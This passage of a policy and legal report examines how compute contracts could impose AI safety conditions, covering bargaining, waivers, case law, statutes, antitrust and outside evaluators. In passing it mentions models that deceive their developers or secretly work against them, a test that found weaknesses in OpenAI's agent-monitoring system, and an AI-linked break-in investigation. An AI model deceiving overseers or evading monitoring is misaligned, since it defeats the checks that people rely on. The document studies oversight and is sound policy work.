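| 3 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 8.75 | 91.25 | 61% |

An early test is therefore easier to enforce than a late one, although it may reveal less about what the finished model can do. The provider's bargaining power also grows as training proceeds, because just before the last stage the developer would pay up to 100 to finish.

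Physical arrangements can help safety conditions survive renegotiation. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts investment in buildings or equipment, which is hard to undo, with contracts, which two parties can quickly undo when it suits them both.

A compute provider could make a similar commitment by promising the machines to another customer if the developer misses its test date. If that customer would charge more than 65 to give them back, a waiver is no longer profitable. This works only when compute is scarce, because otherwise the developer can move the run to another provider with spare machines at the usual price.

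New evidence also gives the companies more to bargain over, as in Dewatripont's model of labour contracts. If a bad result arrived before stage 3, the provider would learn how much it could charge for a waiver.

### Relief from fees during a safety pause

A contract could cancel the take-or-pay fee of 40 during a verified safety pause, which would make honest reporting less costly, as the previous section showed. The provider would then earn 10 from re-letting the compute instead of the 15 it expected from the run, or nothing if it found no other customer.

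Relief also gives the developer a reason to file false reports, especially when business is bad. Suppose demand falls and the run is worth only 15 to the developer. If it went ahead, it would lose 25 after paying the fee. If it could claim that it was stopping for safety rather than commercial reasons, it would lose nothing.

An independent tester could check the claim, but the developer would still risk a false one if the worst outcome were paying the ordinary fee, so the contract also needs a penalty. The penalty must exceed 25 if the tester exposes false claims half the time, while just over 6 is enough at an 80% detection rate. But an honest developer may also be penalized if the tester can't reproduce its alarming result, which would discourage the reports that the relief is meant to encourage.

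Postponing the payments is a safer form of relief. If a pause lasts three months, the companies could add three months to the end of the contract. The developer would avoid paying for idle machines during the pause, but would gain little by calling a pause just to escape an expensive commitment.

The contract could also require a developer that claims relief to pause the model everywhere. In the hold-up example, the developer used a false report to threaten to move its run to a rival provider. Under this rule, it would have to give up the run to claim the relief.

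Fee relief does not prevent a waiver, because the two companies still gain 65 by restarting the run after the developer has reported the danger.

### Secret side agreements

Two companies need a reason to accept a firm condition, because it costs them 13 on average if the chance of danger is 20%. They might accept it to reassure a government or a large customer. If a customer will pay 20 more for the developer's services with the condition in place, the companies gain 7 on average by accepting it.

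They gain more if they show the customer the public contract and secretly agree to ignore the condition, because they collect the extra 20 and keep the run. The temptation to do this grows with the amount outsiders will pay for reassurance.

Even open renegotiation can make such a promise worthless. Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) gives the example of a labour contract meant to deter a rival.

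When parties can contract in secret, outsiders also cannot see which contract is in force. In a 1991 paper, Michael Katz studied contracts that outsiders cannot observe. Such contracts often provide little commitment, because outsiders know that the parties could have signed something else. Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard found in 1995 that when one party has private information, a public contract can still influence competitors in some circumstances, even if the parties can renegotiate it in secret.

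More recent work distinguishes contracts that others can see from those they cannot. According to *Commitment without Reputation*, if everyone can observe the contract, a player who moves second can secure the best result available from strategies that survive renegotiation. This would help enforce a safety condition only if a strategy of suspending dangerous runs survived renegotiation.

A public register of amendments might deter secret waivers. If courts enforced only registered waivers, a provider that restarted a run under a secret deal could not sue for the higher fee it was promised. But it could ask for payment upfront or charge more for another service. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI uses confidential order forms, which leave a lot of room to hide new terms.

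The companies must also stand to lose heavily if they are caught. If a secret waiver gains them 65 and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it, they must expect to lose more than about 217 when caught for the waiver to be deterred. An employee who reported the side agreement, or an auditor who compared the test results with the machines' power use, could raise the chance of discovery.

### When a firm condition costs more than it saves

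These designs are meant to make a safety condition harder to waive, which is harmful if most alarms are false. Suppose the companies always waive a condition they can waive, while a firm condition always stops the run. After each alarm, the combined payoff to everyone, including outsiders, is 10 under the firm condition. Under the waivable condition, it averages 75 − 150*p*, where *p* is the share of alarms that are true. The firm condition is better only if *p* is above about 43%, the break-even chance of harm in the hold-up example.

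A third option is an independent retest. The table below assumes that it costs 5, is always right, and decides whether the run restarts.

| Share of alarms that are true | Firm condition | Always waived | Independent retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 67.5 | 66.75 |
| 20% | 10 | 45 | 57 |
| 43% | 10 | about 10 | about 42 |
| 70% | 10 | −30 | 24.5 |
| 95% | 10 | −67.5 | 8.25 |

The retest is the best of the three options when between about 6% and 92% of alarms are true. In practice the range would be narrower, because no test of an AI model is always right. The retest also needs to be combined with a veto so that the companies can't overrule the result.

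The 43% threshold depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a dangerous run would cost outsiders 1,500 instead of 150, a firm condition would be better than a waivable one whenever more than about 4% of alarms were true. A condition that usually stops safe models could therefore be worth having for the worst dangers, though it would mostly waste compute for smaller ones.

The final table compares the designs, using the harm of 150 and the joint gain of 65 from the example.

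| Design | What it requires | Whom it binds | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for bargaining | A court that enforces the rules | Each company, for the other's benefit | Both companies still gain from a waiver |
| Veto for those at risk | A representative that would lose more than 65, sees the test results and can block a replacement contract | Both companies | The companies buy its consent, or it holds up a safe run |
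| Payment to an outsider | A recipient that cannot agree to take less | Both companies | The recipient settles for a smaller sum |
| Consent from many parties | Signatories who bear some of the harm | Both companies | Disagreement stops safe and dangerous runs equally often |
| Liability or a deposit | More than 65 of expected loss, and the money to pay it | Both companies | Bankruptcy, or early return of the deposit |
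| Insurance | An insurer with a veto and more than 65 at stake | Both companies | A low policy limit makes the insurer's consent cheap |
| Staged release | Fresh tests, and other customers for the machines | The developer, which loses compute if it stays silent | The companies skip a test, especially near the end |
| Fee relief | Independent checks, and a penalty for false claims | The provider, which gives up its fee | False reports, and no protection against a waiver |

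## How courts treat safety conditions, waivers and outsiders' rights

Several of the designs in the previous section depend on courts to enforce them. A judge could let two companies cancel a veto held by the people at risk, or refuse to enforce a large penalty for concealment. Courts in the United States and England do not appear to have ruled on a safety condition in a compute contract. The closest rules come from disputes over gold mines, office rent, a farm-machinery dealership and a drug company.

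### Why two companies can usually undo their own restriction

In *Beatty v. Guggenheim* (1919), the New York Court of Appeals held that parties can waive a contract term without writing, even if the contract requires waivers to be written. A mining company had sent an agent to the Yukon to investigate claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and said that neither side could waive that rule except in writing. He bought a share in some nearby claims, and the company's president and general manager knew and agreed. When the agent claimed his profits, the company argued that there was no written waiver, and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," and that this applied to the clause requiring writing as it did to any other.

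New York has since changed part of this by statute. If a contract rules out oral changes, an oral change that neither side has acted on is now generally invalid there.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position under English law in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock owed more than £12,000 for serviced offices in London. The trial judge found that a credit controller at MWB, which ran the offices, had agreed by telephone to let Rock pay later. Her boss rejected the plan and MWB locked Rock out. The Supreme Court held that the telephone agreement was invalid because the contract required both sides to sign any variation. In Lord Sumption's view, parties can agree to any terms they like until they sign, but can then change them only as far as the contract allows.

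A clause like MWB's would stop a sales manager from waiving a safety condition over the phone. Any waiver would also have to be in a signed document, which a regulator or a victim's lawyer might later obtain. But needing a signature would not stop two companies with $65 million to gain, as in the running example, from waiving the condition. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result for narrower reasons, noted that nobody doubts the parties can remove such a clause by a written variation.

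Under the doctrine of *estoppel*, an English court might also hold a provider to an informal waiver, even if the contract requires waivers to be in writing, if the provider told the developer that the waiver was valid and the developer relied on that. The court in *Rock* set a demanding test, requiring both a clear representation that the change was valid and something more than the informal promise itself.

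### Should parties be able to promise never to amend?

Christine Jolls argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997) that courts should be more willing to enforce agreements not to modify a contract, because both parties can be better off if they commit to its terms at the start. Kevin Davis also examined such agreements in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* (2006). In the earlier example, a promise not to modify the contract could help persuade the provider to buy the security hardware.

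In *Contracting for Self-Denial*, Morgan (2017) defends a more modest practice, enforcing clauses in English law that require contract changes to be in writing. He compares them with clauses stating that the written contract is the whole agreement, which English courts already enforce.

Lord Briggs objected in *Rock* that a private rule differs from a statute. Parliament can require certain contracts to be in writing, and only Parliament can lift that requirement. He thought two parties who invent a rule for themselves must be free to abandon it together. Lord Sumption answered that most contracts restrict what the parties may do later, and that international sales law already enforces writing requirements without any logical difficulty. His answer covers only the form of a change, so it doesn't follow that he would have enforced a ban on change altogether.

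A ban on waivers would also stop the companies from restarting a safe model after a false alarm. The more serious problem for safety conditions is that neither company would sue over a waiver they both want, so even a court that followed Jolls would never hear the case unless someone else had a right to bring it.

### When an outsider's right becomes permanent

In both countries, a contract can give enforceable rights to someone who didn't sign it, but it is hard to stop the signatories from later taking those rights away.

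The Illinois Supreme Court's *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) shows how much timing matters. Four people had sold a farm-machinery dealership for $350,000, payable in instalments. One of the buyers, Dean Etheridge, later sold half his shares to August Engelhaupt, who promised to pay half of what Etheridge owed the sellers. In February 1986 Engelhaupt instead paid $83,385 to a bank that had acquired Etheridge's rights, and the bank accepted this as full payment. The sellers sued the next month.

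Under an Illinois rule of 1884 the sellers would have won, because an outsider's right became permanent as soon as the parties made the contract. The court abandoned that rule for section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, which it described as the majority view. Unless the contract makes the right irrevocable, the parties can change or cancel it until the outsider, unaware of the change, does one of three things:

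- significantly changes its position in justified reliance on the promise;
- sues to enforce the promise;
- assents to the promise at the request of one of the parties.

The court sent the case back to be decided under the new rule.

The future victims of a cyberattack will probably have done none of these things when the companies sign a waiver, since most will never have heard of the contract. A named representative could assent on the day the companies sign the contract if one of them asked it to, or the contract could declare the right irrevocable. Under American law, the representative must also be an intended beneficiary, which RVCC's textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* defines as someone the parties meant to benefit.

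English law works in much the same way under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist when the contract is signed, so "victims of attacks by the developer's models" might qualify. Once the outsider has told the promisor that it assents, or has relied on the term in a way the promisor knew about or should have foreseen, section 2 bars the parties from cancelling the contract, or varying it so as to alter the right, without the outsider's consent.

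The Act leaves several ways out, and a careful lawyer for the outsiders would have to close each of them.

- The parties can state in the contract that they may vary it without the outsider's consent.
- The official *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999) point out that "variation" means a change by further agreement. If the original contract lets the provider waive the condition on its own, section 2 probably does not apply.
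- A court can dispense with consent if nobody can trace the outsider, or if nobody can establish whether it relied on the term. It may order compensation instead. A large class of unknown victims is more exposed to this than a named charity.
- The developer can use most defences against the outsider that it could have used against the provider.

The wording of the condition matters just as much. If it says only that the provider *may* suspend compute after a dangerous finding, a provider that does nothing breaks no promise, and the outsider has nothing to enforce. For the outsider to have a claim, the developer has to promise not to run the model. English courts readily grant injunctions against breaking an express promise not to do something, and the Act gives the outsider the same remedies as a party. Neither system stops a representative from selling its consent.

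### How a Delaware court judged a discovery made after signing

Courts have developed the law on bad news that arrives between signing and performance most fully in company takeover cases. In April 2017 the German healthcare company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American generic drug maker, for $34 a share. Fresenius could refuse to complete the purchase if Akorn suffered a "Material Adverse Effect", or if Akorn's statements about following drug regulations proved wrong in ways that would be expected to cause one.

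Akorn's profits collapsed within months. Then anonymous letters alleged that the company was breaking the rules on drug development and quality. Fresenius had bargained for a right of reasonable access to Akorn's staff and information, and used it to send in lawyers and technical experts. They found serious, widespread problems with the reliability of Akorn's data. Fresenius ended the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

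The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Fresenius in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Material Adverse Effect* (2018), a Delaware court had never before let a buyer terminate an acquisition because of a material adverse effect.

The contract's definition was circular, since it described a Material Adverse Effect as something that "has a material adverse effect". The court still applied it rather than rejecting it as too vague. It drew on earlier cases, which asked whether the damage to long-term earnings would last for years rather than months, and compared each quarter with the same quarter a year before to account for seasonal swings. Akorn's operating income had fallen by 84% and 89% in the first two quarters after signing and had turned into a loss in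 the next. No particular percentage decides the question, though. In an earlier case, a meat producer's quarterly earnings fell by 64% and the court still made the buyer complete the deal, because the slump was cyclical.

Fresenius had to prove its case in *Akorn* on the balance of probabilities, and the parties produced 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions. A compute provider that relied on a safety condition in Delaware would probably have to meet the same standard, and it could hardly succeed without a right of access to the developer's tests similar to the one Fresenius had.

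The court also asked which side had accepted which risk. Fresenius bore the risk of wars, recessions and changes in the law, but Akorn kept the risks of its own business, which it knew more about and was better placed to prevent. By that reasoning, a court might expect the developer to bear the risk that its model proves dangerous, unless the contract allocates that risk differently.

In England, a provider's knowledge at signing could count against it. The High Court held in *Grupo Hotelero Urvasco v Carey Value Added* (2013) that a lender could not rely on a change in the borrower's finances if the lender had known about it from the start. Reed Smith reads *Akorn* as reinforcing Delaware's more generous approach to buyers that had doubts before signing.

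The case took more than five months from Fresenius's notice to the trial judgment, even on a highly expedited timetable, and the appeal took another two. Astra went from first warning to release in less than a month. In a dispute that fast, the company that controls the machines would already have decided what happened by the time a court ruled on who owed money.

*Akorn* is also a weaker guide because Fresenius wanted to leave the deal, so it had every reason to investigate and go to court. A provider that profits from the developer's work may prefer not to find out. In *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, Slack and Glasser (2018) expected the ruling to give buyers more leverage to renegotiate the price before closing. A safety condition could give a provider similar leverage.

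### Two safety clauses in court

A *harm clause*, modelled on Musk's claim about SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, would let the provider take back its machines if the developer's AI harms humanity. An *evaluator clause* would suspend compute for a model when a named evaluator states in writing that the model has a listed capability. The suspension would last until the same evaluator states that the safeguards are adequate.

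The harm clause might survive a challenge for vagueness. American courts ask whether a term gives them a basis for identifying a breach and choosing a remedy, and English courts try hard to find a meaning in commercial contracts, especially once the parties have begun to perform. But a court that upholds a vague clause may read it narrowly. A judge could easily decide that a break-in at one company falls far short of harm to "humanity". A provider that had already switched off the machines would then be in breach. With the evaluator clause, the court mostly needs to check whether the document exists and came from the right organisation.

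English courts generally treat an agreed expert's decision as binding, even if it is mistaken, provided the expert answered the question the parties asked. American courts have long given similar weight to architects' certificates in building contracts. A developer could still undermine the clause by refusing the evaluator access. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury November* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat a condition as fulfilled merely because one party had wrongfully prevented its fulfilment, leaving the other party to claim damages. An English contract should therefore state that refusing access counts as a dangerous finding.

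Good faith restrains the provider more under the harm clause, because someone has to judge what counts as harm. New York courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, which includes not using a discretion arbitrarily or irrationally. English law has no such general duty, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) that a party with a contractual discretion must use it rationally. If SpaceX invoked a harm clause in the week that another customer offered a higher rent, Anthropic's lawyers would have a good argument under either law. Their argument against an ordinary 90-day notice would be much weaker, because that notice needs no reason.

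If a provider raises a false alarm in the middle of a training run and the developer agrees to pay more, the developer may be able to recover the increase. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier refused to keep delivering parts for Navy radar sets unless the buyer paid higher prices, and the buyer couldn't find the parts elsewhere in time. New York's highest court let the buyer recover the increase because it had agreed under *economic duress*. A developer could argue the same if no other provider had enough chips, as long as it objected promptly once the threat had passed. English courts also set aside deals made under a threat to break a contract if the victim had no reasonable alternative.

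A provider that demands money to waive a genuine finding under the evaluator clause is in a stronger position, because it has a right to the suspension. The UK Supreme Court held in *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021) that lawful pressure amounts to duress only in rare cases. The law of duress therefore offers some protection against false alarms, but it does not protect outsiders when the developer willingly buys a waiver.

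Penalties cause more trouble for the contract designs in the earlier sections. American courts enforce an agreed sum for breach only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. In the running example, deterring concealment could take a penalty of more than $600 million. An American court would probably refuse to enforce it, because the provider loses nothing when the developer hides a finding and the harm falls on people outside the contract.

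English law may be more flexible. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the test has been whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. A provider could cite its reputation, its network's security and its exposure to lawsuits. These interests might justify a sum well above its measurable loss, though $600 million would still be hard to defend.

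The English rule on penalties applies only to a breach of contract. A dangerous test result is not a breach, so the rule does not cover a clause that only suspends the compute and the fee after such a result. A clause that attaches consequences to the finding is therefore safer than one that penalises the developer for having a dangerous model.

### Duties that the companies cannot waive

Statutes avoid the problem of consent because the companies owe these duties to the public. Under California's Civil Code, for example, a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason.

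California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No compute provider can release a developer from these duties. If a published framework requires a pause after a Critical finding, the developer has to pause, but it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The term "critical safety incident" mostly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers outside testing, so a dangerous test result does not in itself count as one.

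New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A contract between two companies can't cancel that obligation, or any duty that Illinois' SB 315 places on a developer, because these are owed to the state.

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Act calls these developers "providers", a term that does not refer to companies that rent out compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft come under these rules for their own models, but renting machines to Anthropic does not make them responsible for testing Claude.

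California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that might train powerful models and to be able to shut them down promptly. SB 53 has no such rule. CoreWeave's contract lets it suspend service to OpenAI if a regulator makes a binding demand, but the duties in SB 53 and the EU AI Act give regulators no obvious basis for making such a demand after a test result.

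American export controls apply to data centres. According to a law firm's advisory published by Mondaq (2026), even operators outside the United States may be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in their buildings, including through a tenant. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A provider therefore has to know whose chips it hosts and who uses them. The controls described in the advisory depend mainly on the chips, their location and the user, and a model's score on a hacking test would not trigger them.

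### When competing providers adopt the same terms

A developer facing a strict safety condition at one provider can move to another, so a condition works better if every provider imposes it. But providers could break competition law by agreeing to do so.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight examined how it would apply to AI developers that agreed to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and "naked" limits on output, without weighing their benefits. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, which balances the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court condemned without this balancing. Exemptions for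 joint research give only partial protection, and Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government support.

The same reasoning would apply to compute providers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to cut off any developer whose model crossed a threshold, a court could see the agreement as three competitors restricting supply. The court might be even more suspicious because all three sell AI models that compete with those developers' models.

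Providers also take an antitrust risk if they agree on common terms for fee relief. The US Supreme Court held in *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980) that beer wholesalers who agreed to stop giving retailers credit had in effect fixed prices. A court could take a similar view of an agreement between providers on whether customers pay during a safety pause.

A condition in a single contract carries much less antitrust risk, because American courts usually judge agreements between a supplier and its customer by the rule of reason. An independent body could publish a model clause and let each provider decide alone whether to use it and what to charge. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction for developers, between a joint promise to slow down and joint safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

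The UK's Competition Act 1998 also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring wider benefits. To qualify, the providers would have to show that the common clause promoted technical or economic progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted competition no more than necessary and left substantial competition in place. A shared definition of the trigger would probably meet that test more easily than a shared decision to cut off a customer.

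## What a compute provider can find out about a model

The evaluator clause in the previous section depends on someone who can test the developer's model and tell the provider the result. Since the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider might hope to find this out itself. How well it can do so depends on whether the contract's condition is about how much compute the developer uses, what the developer uses it for, or what the resulting model can do.

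Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and trains on them for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. The provider can multiply these numbers to estimate that training took about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. From the steady power use and the traffic between machines, it might guess that the developer trained one large model, but it would not know whether that model could hack into a bank.

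### What providers can see

The idea that cloud companies should check on AI developers owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute providers to banks. Banks verify their customers' identities, keep records, look into suspicious transactions and sometimes refuse service. The paper mainly argues that the law should impose such duties on compute providers, but adds that a provider could write safety rules into its own terms of service and enforce them.

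They studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to learn what data the companies already hold.

| Fact | Evidence the provider has | How far the provider can trust it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute | Chips rented and hours used, from billing records | Customers can hardly falsify it |
| What the compute is for | Power use, network traffic and chip activity | It separates broad categories, such as training and serving customers, but a customer could disguise its work at some cost in efficiency |
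| What the model can do | None, unless the customer shares code, data or test results | Depends on the customer |

Guessing the purpose of a job is hard. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which software identified which of ten types of AI model a job involved, with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Even 95% accuracy may not be good enough. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that a safety condition has suspended, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the suspended runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

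Heim and colleagues also concluded that a provider would need to see a customer's code or data to check whether the customer had run a particular safety test. This matters because a provider can learn something from a developer's silence if it knows that a conclusive test took place, as the section on hidden findings showed.

A provider can easily shut down a customer's whole account, but Heim and colleagues judged that it could not shut off a single model without looking at the customer's code or data. Halting only one model wastes less compute, but the provider has to rely on the developer to do it.

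### Objections from privacy and competition

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data except to keep the machines running or to comply with the law. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to that code and data unacceptable. Even technical records can reveal details of a customer's work, and European data protection law limits what a provider may do with personal data. Customers may also fear that a government will demand whatever the provider collects. If only one country required such monitoring, some customers would move their work elsewhere.

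The competition problems may be worse for a private contract. Anthropic would be unlikely to want its competitors Google or Amazon studying its training runs. If a developer uses several clouds, each provider also sees only part of its work. The providers could pool their records, but Heim and colleagues warn that this could expose commercial secrets and raise antitrust questions. New duties could also burden small providers more than large ones and concentrate the market further.

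Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer have close financial ties, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps limits on such partnerships. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is an example of such ties.

### What has changed since 2024

Heim and colleagues built their proposal around President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

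The US government has since gone furthest in checking who the customer is. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule on rented compute abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If a data centre does not answer the bureau's questions about its customers, the bureau treats it as a possible violator. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it applies according to the customer and the number of chips, regardless of what the models can do.

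The technical tools have improved more slowly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few things that outsiders can verify now or soon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. One such tool is *confidential computing*, in which a protected part of the chip runs a program and issues a signed statement about it without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a model got a certain score on a named test. Some recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, but the Oxford group considers it ready only for less sensitive work on a limited scale.

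A contract could avoid these difficulties by using the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger. This trigger would be easy to prove, but it would become less accurate over a long contract. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that the cost of training a model to a given performance falls as chips and algorithms improve. If the compute needed halved every year, a developer limited to 10^26 operations could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at signing.

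Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute. And the parties might disagree about which compute to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that vague counting rules create loopholes and can discourage safety work, for example if safety training counts toward a developer's limit.

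### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 researchers proposed a more detailed way to check what developers use their compute for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. His aim is to slow the development of more capable AI. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such a report could work:

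1. The developer logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time, together with details such as who started the job and which model or data it used.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit. If one chip counts as 2.5 H100s, for example, 100,000 hours on it become 250,000 H100-hours.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs could make models more capable, and the developer estimates how much compute sat idle.
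4. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
5. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

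Lifland explains that the auditor has to establish that the developer is using its visible compute as claimed and has no hidden compute. Providers could help the auditor find hidden compute. If they billed the developer for 90 million chip-hours and the developer logged only 80 million, the auditor knows that 10 million are missing from the log.

The logs may still be wrong. Dean and Larsen mention executives who deceive the auditor, staff who stretch the definition of harmless research, and groups that hide work from their own management. They want developers to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial filings or under a dedicated regulation.

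Dean and Larsen think the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure". That figure is an estimate for a proposed scheme and assumes that a developer would accept the extra measures. Nobody has yet measured an error rate by auditing a leading developer this way.

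An error of 6% would be tolerable for some purposes. If a developer had promised to use at most 20% of its compute to make models more capable, and the error were six percentage points of its total compute, the true share could be as high as 26%, still far below 66%. A safety condition that suspends a single training run is harder to check. For a developer with the equivalent of 500,000 of the chips in the opening example, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could carry out a training run of just over 10^26 operations in 100 days while the published totals looked normal.

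The disclosures would therefore be most useful after a finding, to check that a developer had stopped. They would not produce the finding, because neither the provider's own records nor an audited allocation report measures what a model can do. Lifland treats capability measurement as a separate need. To learn what a model can do, a provider needs someone who has tested it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

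Developers publish a good deal about their own tests, but outsiders can check little of it. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from public documents by 12 model developers and found that only 21% could be directly verified from the information released. The study was a small trial that used its own scoring system, so the exact share matters less than that it was low.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for slowing AI development that began with placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to Holland & Knight, the evaluators would have lasting, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

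The terms discussed in negotiations were less generous. Reuters reported in October that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. It reported that they had also discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. But Reuters had seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

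The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill. Two non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI's changes had removed nothing else important to them. They also acknowledged that they had worried, while drafting and redacting the report, about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident.

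Anthropic published firmer terms on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But bank inspectors work for the state, and a bank cannot choose them.

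Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A provider worried about those weapons would therefore be relying on a review that Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing.

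On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

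METR has published several assessments, including a review in October and November of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report (METR, 2026). In another, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work can uncover problems that a developer has missed or would rather not mention. This makes concealment more likely to be detected, so a contract can deter it with a smaller penalty.

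### A finding without the trade secrets

The published terms of these agreements give compute providers no right to the results. A provider would learn of a danger when the public did, perhaps months after the evaluator. Apollo's four-month assignment is much longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.

A contract could require the evaluator to send the provider a short certificate listing the model, the date and the test, and stating whether the model had the listed capability. The evaluator would keep the evidence. METR similarly separated private evidence from public findings for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

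Researchers are also working on technical versions of this idea. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a closed computing environment that would examine a developer's workloads and release only a statement in a format agreed in advance. The environment would rely on repeated calculations and physical monitoring, so neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment.

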